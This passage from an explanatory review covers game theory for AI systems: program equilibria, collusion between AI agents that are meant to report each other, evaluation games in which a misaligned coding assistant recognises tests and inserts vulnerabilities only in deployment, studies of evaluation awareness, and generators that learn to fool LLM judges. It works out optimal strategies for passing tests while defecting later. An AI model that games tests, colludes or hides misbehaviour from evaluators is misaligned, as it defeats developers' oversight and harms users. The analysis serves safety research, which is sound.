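4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if *S* is provable, then *P*. That is exactly what *S* says, so the system has proved *S*.
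5. Since *S* is provable, *P* follows.

The argument still works when proofs are limited in length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need identical code. Neither developer can gain by switching to another program, because no opponent can get a payoff above 2 against FairBot.

CupodBot has a friendlier default, cooperating unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Surprisingly, two copies of it both defect by the same logic, because a proof that both will defect would cause both to defect.

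Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when their version of FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof in the paper's formal system into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. The proof assistant Lean checked this result and the others in the paper.

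Searching for such proofs is impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do without running them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that no general method can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Simpler code analysis also failed in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other. It was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

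### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a type of result that shows how many outcomes an equilibrium can support. Under this theorem, program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least its *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to if it responds as well as it can.

The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. The developers agree on an outcome and two programs. Each program plays its part in that outcome if its opponent's code matches the agreed code, and otherwise holds the opponent to its minimax payoff.

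We can apply this to the writer and reviewer from the first example, where the reviewer can't see the quality of the work. The writer's minimax payoff is 1 and the reviewer's is −1. Suppose they agree that the writer's program will work quickly with probability *q* and the reviewer's will pass everything. The writer then averages 1 + 2*q* and the reviewer −4*q*. If the writer's code differs from the agreed program, the reviewer's program checks everything, and the writer gets at most 1. If the reviewer's code differs, the writer's program always works quickly, and the reviewer gets at most −1.

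Every value of *q* from 0 to 1/4 therefore gives an equilibrium. At *q* = 0, all the work is careful, nobody checks it, and the reviewer gets 0, compared with −2/3 as a Stackelberg leader. At *q* = 1/4, the writer gets 1.5 and the reviewer gets −1, the same payoffs as when there is no code to read.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the developers will reach. A Stackelberg leader can select one by choosing first, but here no developer goes first. The original game's equilibria also remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because a developer who faces such a program can't do better than defect.

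### Simulating the opponent

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, the program simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a policy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

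With *ε* = 5 per cent, two such programs always cooperate. The innermost simulation cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it copies that choice. The chain of simulations has 20 runs on average. Against one of these programs, a program that always defects gets a payoff of 0 in 95 per cent of cases and 3 in the other 5 per cent. Its average is 0.15, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

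According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), this simulation method supports fewer equilibria than the folk theorem allows, even with two players, and works badly with more. With three players, each program would have to simulate two opponents, and each simulation would usually start two more. The number of simulations would therefore nearly double at every level, and the process would probably never end.

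### Paying to simulate one side

Often only one side can run the other's code, and doing so takes money or computing power. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes an investor, Alice, who could let a company's AI system manage her $100,000 savings. If the system cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses everything and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect, so she keeps her savings.

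If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do, the game has an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts the company blindly. Simulating saves her $100,000 × *d* on average, where *d* is the probability that the system defects, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when *d* = 7 per cent. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent between the two when Alice trusts it blindly one time in six. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

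As with the reviewer's checks, a lower price doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $1,000 she would still simulate five times in six, but the system would defect only 1 per cent of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750. If simulating costs more than $20,000, it isn't worthwhile and she walks away. The equilibrium in which she walks away also exists at $7,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The trust condition means that both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to an action first. The proof also assumes that when the simulator has several best responses, the simulated player gets the same payoff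 from each.

In other games, simulation can do harm. In a zero-sum game, any gain to the simulator is the other player's loss. Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, but one has to protect their share with a four-letter password. The other would never risk guessing among 456,976 possible passwords, but could find the right one by simulating the password's owner. The owner expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

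The model assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate and even predicts the other player's random choices. It also assumes that the company deploys the same system that Alice simulated, and that the system can't react to being simulated. The last assumption is also crucial when developers use simulations to test AI systems.

### Simulations inside simulations

Two systems could instead watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Systems that have just watched one know they are in the real encounter, where nobody will react to what they do, so they defect.

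Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let the simulated systems watch a simulation too, and so on. Each attempt to start another simulation fails with a small probability, such as 1 per cent, which keeps the chain finite. The systems in the deepest simulation act first, with no simulation to observe. The systems one level up see those actions before choosing their own, and this continues up to the real systems. Only the real actions affect the payoffs, but no system can tell whether it is real.

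Suppose every system cooperates unless it has seen a defection, and each simulation starts with probability *p*. A system that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − *p*. If it is real, it gets 3 by defecting. If it is simulated and defects, every system above it sees the defection and also defects, so the real payoff is 0. Defecting therefore gives 3(1 − *p*) on average, compared with 2 for cooperating, so cooperation is an equilibrium if *p* is at least 1/3. With *p* = 0.99, defecting would give only 0.03 on average.

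Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which payoffs in each round count for *p* times as much as those in the round before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. When the repeated game's weights are scaled to add up to 1, the round after *k* earlier ones has weight *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). This is also the probability that the real encounter in the simulation game comes after exactly *k* simulations. Any pair of policies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

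The folk theorem for repeated games then carries over, for any number of players, and so does the problem of equilibrium selection. For example, one system could refuse to cooperate unless the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations was divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect such bad outcomes to be rare in practice, because the players have to agree to use the simulation device and wouldn't do so if it made them worse off.

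### When systems see only part of each other's policies

An AI system may know which company made another system, or have seen some of its answers, without having its code. Duclaux and colleagues model this *partial transparency* by giving each program as input a belief that assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be using.

A *transparency map* determines, for each program the opponent could submit, what belief a program receives about it. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the true program, both programs can read each other fully. If the belief is the same for every program, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game. The system's designer controls the map, so the beliefs don't have to follow from the players' policies by Bayes' rule, unlike in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

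The main theorem depends on whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action it might want to take, there is a replacement program that

- gives the opponent exactly the same belief as the original, and
- takes the desired action when it receives that belief.

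If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomisation lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. Suppose one player's program takes an action that isn't a best response to the other's action. That player could switch to a program that looks the same but takes a better action. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, and the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. Conversely, programs that always play an ordinary Nash equilibrium remain in equilibrium whatever the map reveals.

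Information about a system can make cooperation possible only if it helps predict how the system will behave. Knowing which base model an agent uses doesn't help if its developer can change every relevant action with a hidden prompt. Seeing an agent's behaviour on a fixed set of test inputs doesn't deter it from behaving differently on other inputs. The same logic applies in Conitzer's model of partial commitment.

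### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, two look for proofs, and four simulate the opponent against simple test programs. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both sides always cooperate in the first group, with a payoff of 2. They cooperate 61 per cent of the time in the second, with a payoff of 1.5, and never in the third, with a payoff of 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses the version of FairBot among the eight with probability at least 1/9.

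To see which equilibrium might emerge, the team simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation. When the team added two programs that each defect only against one specific opponent, the share that did so fell to 97.5 per cent.

For partial transparency, the belief assigned more probability to programs that resembled the opponent's actual program. One set of maps measured resemblance by behaviour and the other by code. The team measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removed. Each program also had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for example, it cooperated only if its belief assigned at least 80 per cent probability to opponents with which it would cooperate.

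The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Maps that compare behaviour | Maps that compare code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and maps that compared behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

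The thresholds are sharp partly because the study used only eight programs, each of which switched from defection to cooperation as soon as its belief reached a fixed level. Some of the results depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer, then repeated the analysis with the other. Populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues did not prove that more transparency always helps, and the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to language models.

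### Seeing only how similar two policies are

An earlier model gives each player even less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and others, the players see only a single number that measures how different their policies are. A player can then use a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is small enough". If one player switches to a policy that defects more, the difference grows and the other player may defect in response.

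This paper also proves a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, some way of measuring the difference between the players' policies makes that outcome an equilibrium. A single number can therefore support about as much cooperation as full access to code, if the measure suits the outcome.

The model also partly solves the selection problem. Suppose the game is symmetric and each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's. The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets this condition, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If the measure of difference also meets a few intuitive requirements, only one equilibrium is Pareto-optimal (no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other), and it gives both players the same payoff. Duclaux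 and colleagues have no such uniqueness result and rely on simulated populations to select an equilibrium.

### Language models that write and read programs

A language model's policy is in its weights, which are billions of numbers that another model can't learn much from reading. But a model can write a short program to act for it, and another model can read that program. Lin and colleagues had language models read an opponent's code and repeatedly improve their own program in response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. The players in those games mostly want the same thing, so the results provide little evidence about trust.

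In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand such programs. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and 84.2 per cent of the time when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

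Agents running Kimi K2 then wrote programs for ten successive matches. Before each match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program, and its new program could read the opponent's current code while running. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

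The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and mostly settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves without needing to read code. Between matches, the agents still adapted to the code they had read, and a language-model judge classified only 9.9 per cent of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. This adaptation is closer to ordinary learning in a repeated game than to program equilibrium.

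Readable code can also mislead a reader. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to write a program that would simulate the opponent's next move, and to disguise it as a simple rule with bland function names and a decoy function. The finished program had the bland names but not the decoy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled which kinds of agents would spread if those with higher scores became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

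In another experiment, two agents running DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This approach is less fragile than CliqueBot, which would have defected because the code was different. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit for tat as a fallback, and those two rules would produce much of the same behaviour even if the programs never compared code.

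### When cooperation is collusion

In all these games, "cooperation" means that the players do better together, but it may hurt people whose payoffs the game leaves out. Alice and the company both gain from honest management of her savings, and nobody loses. By contrast, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an example in which sellers promise to match their competitors' prices. A seller that cuts its price then wins no customers, because the others immediately match it. Charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for every seller, so buyers pay more.

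AI systems that are supposed to check each other can collude in the same way. Suppose each of two agents gains by reporting the other's mistakes, but both would be better off if neither reported anything. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the developer wants both agents to defect. The mechanisms that let Alice trust the company would also let these agents trust each other to keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat the cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, and suggest that developers should control how much agents can learn about one another.

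The theorem about undetectable deviations is a reason to withhold information that would show an agent whether its partner will report a mistake. Without that information, the agent can't choose to stay silent only when its partner will too. A human overseer may still need the information, so a developer might let the overseer inspect both agents' code without showing it to the agents.

Strictly opposed payoffs also protect against collusion. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's minimax payoff equals its equilibrium payoff. Any outcome that gives one player more gives the other less than its minimax payoff, so the folk theorem adds no new equilibrium payoffs. Two debaters with strictly opposed rewards therefore gain nothing by colluding, even if they can read each other's code. This protection fails if the debaters care about something other than the reward, such as avoiding a change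 to their shared weights, because the game is then no longer zero-sum.

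## What does a test show if the tested system knows it may be a test?

Simulating the company's system protected Alice's savings because the system acted the same way in the simulation as it would have with real money. Developers rely on a similar assumption when they use a model's outputs on a set of test tasks to decide whether to deploy it. They expect it to behave the same way after release. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this inference for a system that acts as though it had chosen its policy with the tests in mind.

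In the evaluation game, the evaluator runs a copy of the system on test tasks, and the copy either complies or defects on each one. If the evaluator then deploys the system, other copies act in the real world. The evaluator sees the test outputs but not the policy behind them.

In the model, all the copies are one player with imperfect recall. A copy in use doesn't remember passing the tests, and if the tests are realistic enough, it has no other way to tell that they are over, so tests and real tasks belong to the same information set. With perfect recall, the system could count tasks and change its behaviour after the last test.

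### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues apply this to a coding assistant that can write secure code (comply) or deliberately insert a vulnerability (defect). The developer runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it complies in all of them. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to defect after deployment. An aligned assistant always complies.

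If a misaligned assistant defected on a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would be strong evidence of safety. A misaligned assistant would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a pass would cut the probability of misalignment from 50 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000.

A misaligned assistant that recognises every test can comply in all of them and defect in all 10,000 uses. Aligned and misaligned assistants are then both certain to pass, so passing leaves the probability of misalignment at 50 per cent. The tests still show that the assistant can write secure code, but they don't show the limit of its ability, because it may have held back.

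Behaving differently during tests doesn't require deliberate planning. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by measuring its rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes.

Now suppose that the misaligned assistant can't tell tests from use. It has to choose one probability of defecting, *p*, for every task. Always complying gains it nothing and always defecting fails the first test, so it has to randomise. Let each defection in use be worth 1 to it, and let complying in use be worth 0, the same as not being in use at all. It passes the tests with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then defects 10,000*p* times on average, so it maximises

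(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*.

A slightly higher *p* adds defections but lowers the chance of passing. The two effects balance when 1 − *p* = 1,000*p*, which gives *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and defects about 10 times in use. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent.

With *N* tests, the best rate is 1/(*N* + 1), and the chance of passing never falls below 1/*e*, about 37 per cent:

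| Tests | Misaligned assistant passes | Defections in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 |

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between *screening*, which keeps misaligned systems out of use, and *disciplining*, which makes those that get through behave better. In this example, adding more tests improves only disciplining.

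### How much depends on the payoffs

These results are very sensitive to the assumption that complying in use is worth exactly 0. If it is worth *u*, the formula in Kovařík and colleagues' paper gives a defection rate of

*p* = 1 − 1,000 / (1,001 × (1 − *u*)),

or zero if this is negative. An assistant for which compliance is worth just 0.001, a thousandth of a defection, never defects, because any defection might cost it all 10,000 uses. But if compliance is slightly unpleasant, with *u* = −0.01, the assistant defects on 1.1 per cent of tasks and passes about one time in 57,000. The figure of 37 per cent therefore belongs to a narrow borderline between perfect discipline and almost perfect screening. A developer who doesn't know the system's payoffs can't tell which of these the tests will achieve.

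The example also assumes that the evaluator recognises every defection and that aligned systems never make mistakes. An aligned assistant that accidentally writes insecure code once in 1,000 tasks passes 37 per cent of the time, as often as the strategic one, so the test result doesn't help the developer tell which of the two it has.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider a harmful action that the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance. A misaligned assistant would always prefer this action to complying. By the same formula, if the assistant values it at least 1/1,001 as much as an open defection, the assistant never defects openly and passes every test. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the evaluator would misjudge those too.

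### When the system occasionally gets a clue

Real systems probably recognise some tests but not others. In a further version of the model, each task either contains a clue that reveals whether the system is in a test or in use, or contains no clue. A misaligned system complies when it knows it is in a test and defects when it knows it is in use. Its choice is harder when there is no clue.

We can work this out for the coding assistant, again with *u* = 0. If a share *a* of the tests and a share *b* of the uses contain a clue, and *p* is now the probability of defecting without one, the assistant maximises

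(1 − (1 − *a*)*p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000(*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*).

| Where clues appear | Defection rate without a clue | Misaligned assistant passes | Defections in use if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| In 90% of tests | 1% | 37% | 100 |
| In 0.1% of uses | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| In 1% of uses | 0 | 100% | 100 |

A test is wasted if it contains clues that it is a test. If 900 of 1,000 tests contain such clues, the other 100 do about as much good as 100 realistic tests would alone. Adding realistic tests still helps.

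Clues in real use are worse for the evaluator. If only one use in a thousand is unmistakably real, the assistant does best to comply whenever it is unsure and wait for a use it knows is real, so it passes every test, however many there are. With clues in 1 per cent of uses, adding tests beyond the 99th makes no difference. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the simpler model that a developer can make the harm as small as it likes by running enough tests.

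### Best in advance or best from here

So far, we have assumed that the misaligned system chooses the policy that is best *in advance*, with the highest expected payoff before the first test. This makes sense if we treat the set of weights as the player. If each run reasons for itself, it can change only its own action, so a different solution concept applies.

In a *causal-decision-theory equilibrium*, or CDT equilibrium, no run gains by departing from the policy once if the system follows it on every other occasion. In causal decision theory, an action's value depends only on what it causes, and one run's choice doesn't cause another's. The run doesn't know whether it is in a test or in use, so it adds up the effects of departing in each position, weighted by the probability of reaching that position.

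*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that a policy that is best in advance always passes this check, so at least one CDT equilibrium always exists. But a game can have other CDT equilibria that are much worse for the player. In the game with 1,000 tests, always defecting is a CDT equilibrium with a payoff of 0, while the policy that is best in advance yields 3.7. If every other run defects, one compliant answer can't get the system through the tests, so no run gains by complying.

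A smaller example from Tewolde et al. shows the difference more clearly. An evaluator tests a system with probability 4/5. If the system behaves well in that test, the evaluator tests it again with probability 4/5. The evaluator deploys the system after at most two tests. Once deployed, the system gets a payoff of 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves badly in a test, it gets 0.

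Always behaving badly yields 2 on average, because the evaluator skips the tests one time in five and bad behavior in use yields 10. A run that departs from this policy once by behaving well is in the first test with probability 0.8. The evaluator then skips the second test with probability 0.2, and the run gets 10 in use, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6. With probability 0.2 the run is already in use and gets 1, which contributes 0.2. The total is 1.8, less than 2, so always behaving badly is a CDT equilibrium.

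If all the runs change together, they can do better. When they behave well with probability *q*, the payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16*q* + 0.64*q*²)(10 − 9*q*),

which peaks at 2.43 when *q* is about 0.55. The runs have a coordination problem with one another, much like the prover and verifier that were stuck with babbling. For the evaluator, the two policies are almost equally bad, with harm in use 20 per cent of the time under the first and 22 per cent under the second.

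A run could also reason by *evidential decision theory*, treating its own choice as evidence of what identical runs will choose. It would then compare policies for its whole information set at once. Because this example has only one information set, the run would choose the policy that is best in advance.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

The payoff in these problems is a polynomial, because a player that can't tell its decisions apart uses the same probability at each one, and the probabilities along a path multiply. Conversely, any problem of maximising a polynomial over a set of probabilities can be rewritten as a decision problem with imperfect recall. Such a polynomial can have many peaks. Finding the highest one is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Even deciding whether a given payoff is approximately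 achievable is NP-hard.

If there is only one probability to choose, we can solve the problem by plotting the curve. This is harder when there are many information sets. For example, an evaluator might test a language model on essays, code and emotional support, and the model might behave perfectly in one area to preserve its chances in another.

CDT equilibria are easier to find because they require only that no small change to the policy raises the payoff, so a program can start with any policy and improve it in small steps. It may stop at a policy that is far from the best. In the two-test example, a system whose initial rate of good behaviour is below about 2 per cent ends up always behaving badly, while one that starts above that rate ends up behaving well 55 per cent of the time. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the comparison to several players. It finds that, under standard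 assumptions, CDT equilibria are strictly easier to compute than Nash or evidential equilibria, and raises the question of whether causal reasoning therefore suits agents with limited computing power.

Tewolde and colleagues measured the practical difference on 61 problems. Some were testing games like the ones above, with several scenarios and up to millions of points in the game tree. Others involved searching for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, while forgetting the unsuitable ones, and the rest were random. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searched for the policy that is best in advance and finished on only 28 per cent of the problems. Methods for finding CDT equilibria finished on 72 to 98 per cent.

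The best of these methods overall came from the *regret matching* family, which picks each action in proportion to how much better it would have done in the past. One version, RM+, found the best payoff of any method on 70 per cent of the problems, compared with 44 per cent for ordinary gradient descent, and was often far faster. This was surprising because researchers had used regret matching mainly for two-player zero-sum games such as poker.

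Evaluators get little protection from the theoretical difficulty of finding a tested system's best policy. On eight testing games for which Tewolde and colleagues list individual results, all the local methods reached the same payoff, and on the three smallest, they used the solver Gurobi to confirm that this payoff was the highest possible. This success isn't guaranteed, because they also constructed a problem on which their local methods end up arbitrarily far below the best policy. Their testing games also fix the evaluator's behaviour, so the results don't cover an evaluator that adapts.

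### How often models recognise tests

The model's predictions depend on how well a system can tell tests from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 AI models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

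The team regards these scores as upper limits on what models notice spontaneously, because it told the models in its question what to look for. The scores are also reliable only if models answer honestly. Even then, an average score can't settle how informative a test is. In the coding example, that depends mostly on whether a few real tasks are unmistakable to the model, and two models with a score of 0.8 could differ greatly on this.

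Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model's answers are not a reliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could separate test questions from ordinary conversations, scoring above 0.7 for every model at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no verbal sign that it suspected a test. Across prompts, the internal signal barely correlated with verbal signs of suspicion. The classifier may partly have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and chat, but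 artificially strengthening the signal made models mention tests more often.

Developers report the same gap in larger models. In June 2026, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

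### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A system's recognising a test does not undermine the test if the system behaves the same way anyway. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. The size and direction of the effect are harder to establish.

Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, using a judge model and tools that read internal activity. It found such cases in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the published results give little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

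A small experiment on a related model suggests that a system looks safer when it knows it may be being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the result very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task and one added sentence, picked as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier experiment.

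Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The evaluation game predicts that a misaligned system will do the opposite and behave better in tests.

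Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models misjudging what a test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain the Fable result, since the added sentence both announced the benchmark and named what it measured. In game-theoretic terms, the AI models responded to a belief about the evaluator's payoffs, whereas the formal model of Kovařík and colleagues assumes the evaluator's rule is known.

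Developers can respond by training a model to ignore whether it is in a test, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, asks the model to behave consistently in tests and in real use. If a model did this, its test results would be an ordinary sample of its behaviour in use, and the simple calculation with a fixed defection rate would apply. But the developer would need evidence from real use to confirm that the model behaves consistently, because test results alone can't show this.

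Testers can also make the tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests that start from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. This could reduce both kinds of clue, because whatever appears in those conversations also appears in the tests. But these tests can't cover situations that arise only once people start using the new model. In the coding example, one such situation in a thousand was enough for a misaligned system to pass every test.

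## How can AI judges be arranged so that honest answers score best?

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. The judge reads a question and a candidate answer, then accepts or rejects the answer without a correct one to compare it with. Developers use these verdicts to train the other model, called the generator, or to pick the best of its outputs.

### Why a wrong answer can be a best response

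The generator gains whenever the judge accepts its answer, so every answer that the judge accepts is a best response. If the generator can solve the problem, the judge will usually accept the right answer. If it can't, its best option is the most convincing wrong answer it can find. In the prover-verifier games, a verifier that fixed its policy first did well because it could choose a sound one. If a judge fixes an unsound policy, its flaws stay the same and the generator can keep exploiting them.

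The damage depends on how often the generator is wrong. Suppose a share *a* of its answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those plus a share *f* of the wrong ones (the judge's *false-positive rate*). The acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by (1 − *a*)*f*, which is at most the generator's error rate, 1 − *a*.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this gap with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that both answered school mathematics problems and judged the answers. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low, and trained it to favour answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The gap did not grow in a control run that rewarded correct answers instead. When the model could reason before answering, it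 was right 84 per cent of the time on a related test, and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. One panel accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all approved it. It let through 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards. When Zhou trained the generator against the panel itself, the figure reached 73 per cent. All three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making a wrong answer look more plausible helps it pass all of them.

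### A judge that answers first

Zhou tested two changes to the judge's instructions on a set of 128 questions. When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2 per cent of them when told to write down its own final answer first and accept the candidate only if the two matched, even though the candidate was still in the prompt. Hiding the candidate until the judge had answered gave about the same false-positive rate on the full test of 1,319 questions, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of the right answers.

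A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong candidate answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so if it had answered independently, it could have accepted at most about 7 per cent of the wrong answers. Under the first instruction it accepted 71.9 per cent, so the candidate answer must have influenced whatever solution the judge worked out.

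Zhou also used the version with the hidden candidate as a training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

### Committing to an answer or to a policy

An ordinary judge is already committed to a policy, and is therefore a Stackelberg leader, if its weights and prompt stay the same for every case. But that policy lets the candidate answer influence the verdict, and the generator can learn what influences it.

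When a judge commits to its own answer to a question, a candidate answer can only match it or fail to match it. Hiding the candidate answer guarantees that it doesn't influence the judge, because the judge sees only the question before answering. If the candidate answer stays in the prompt, researchers have to measure whether the judge's answer is independent of it.

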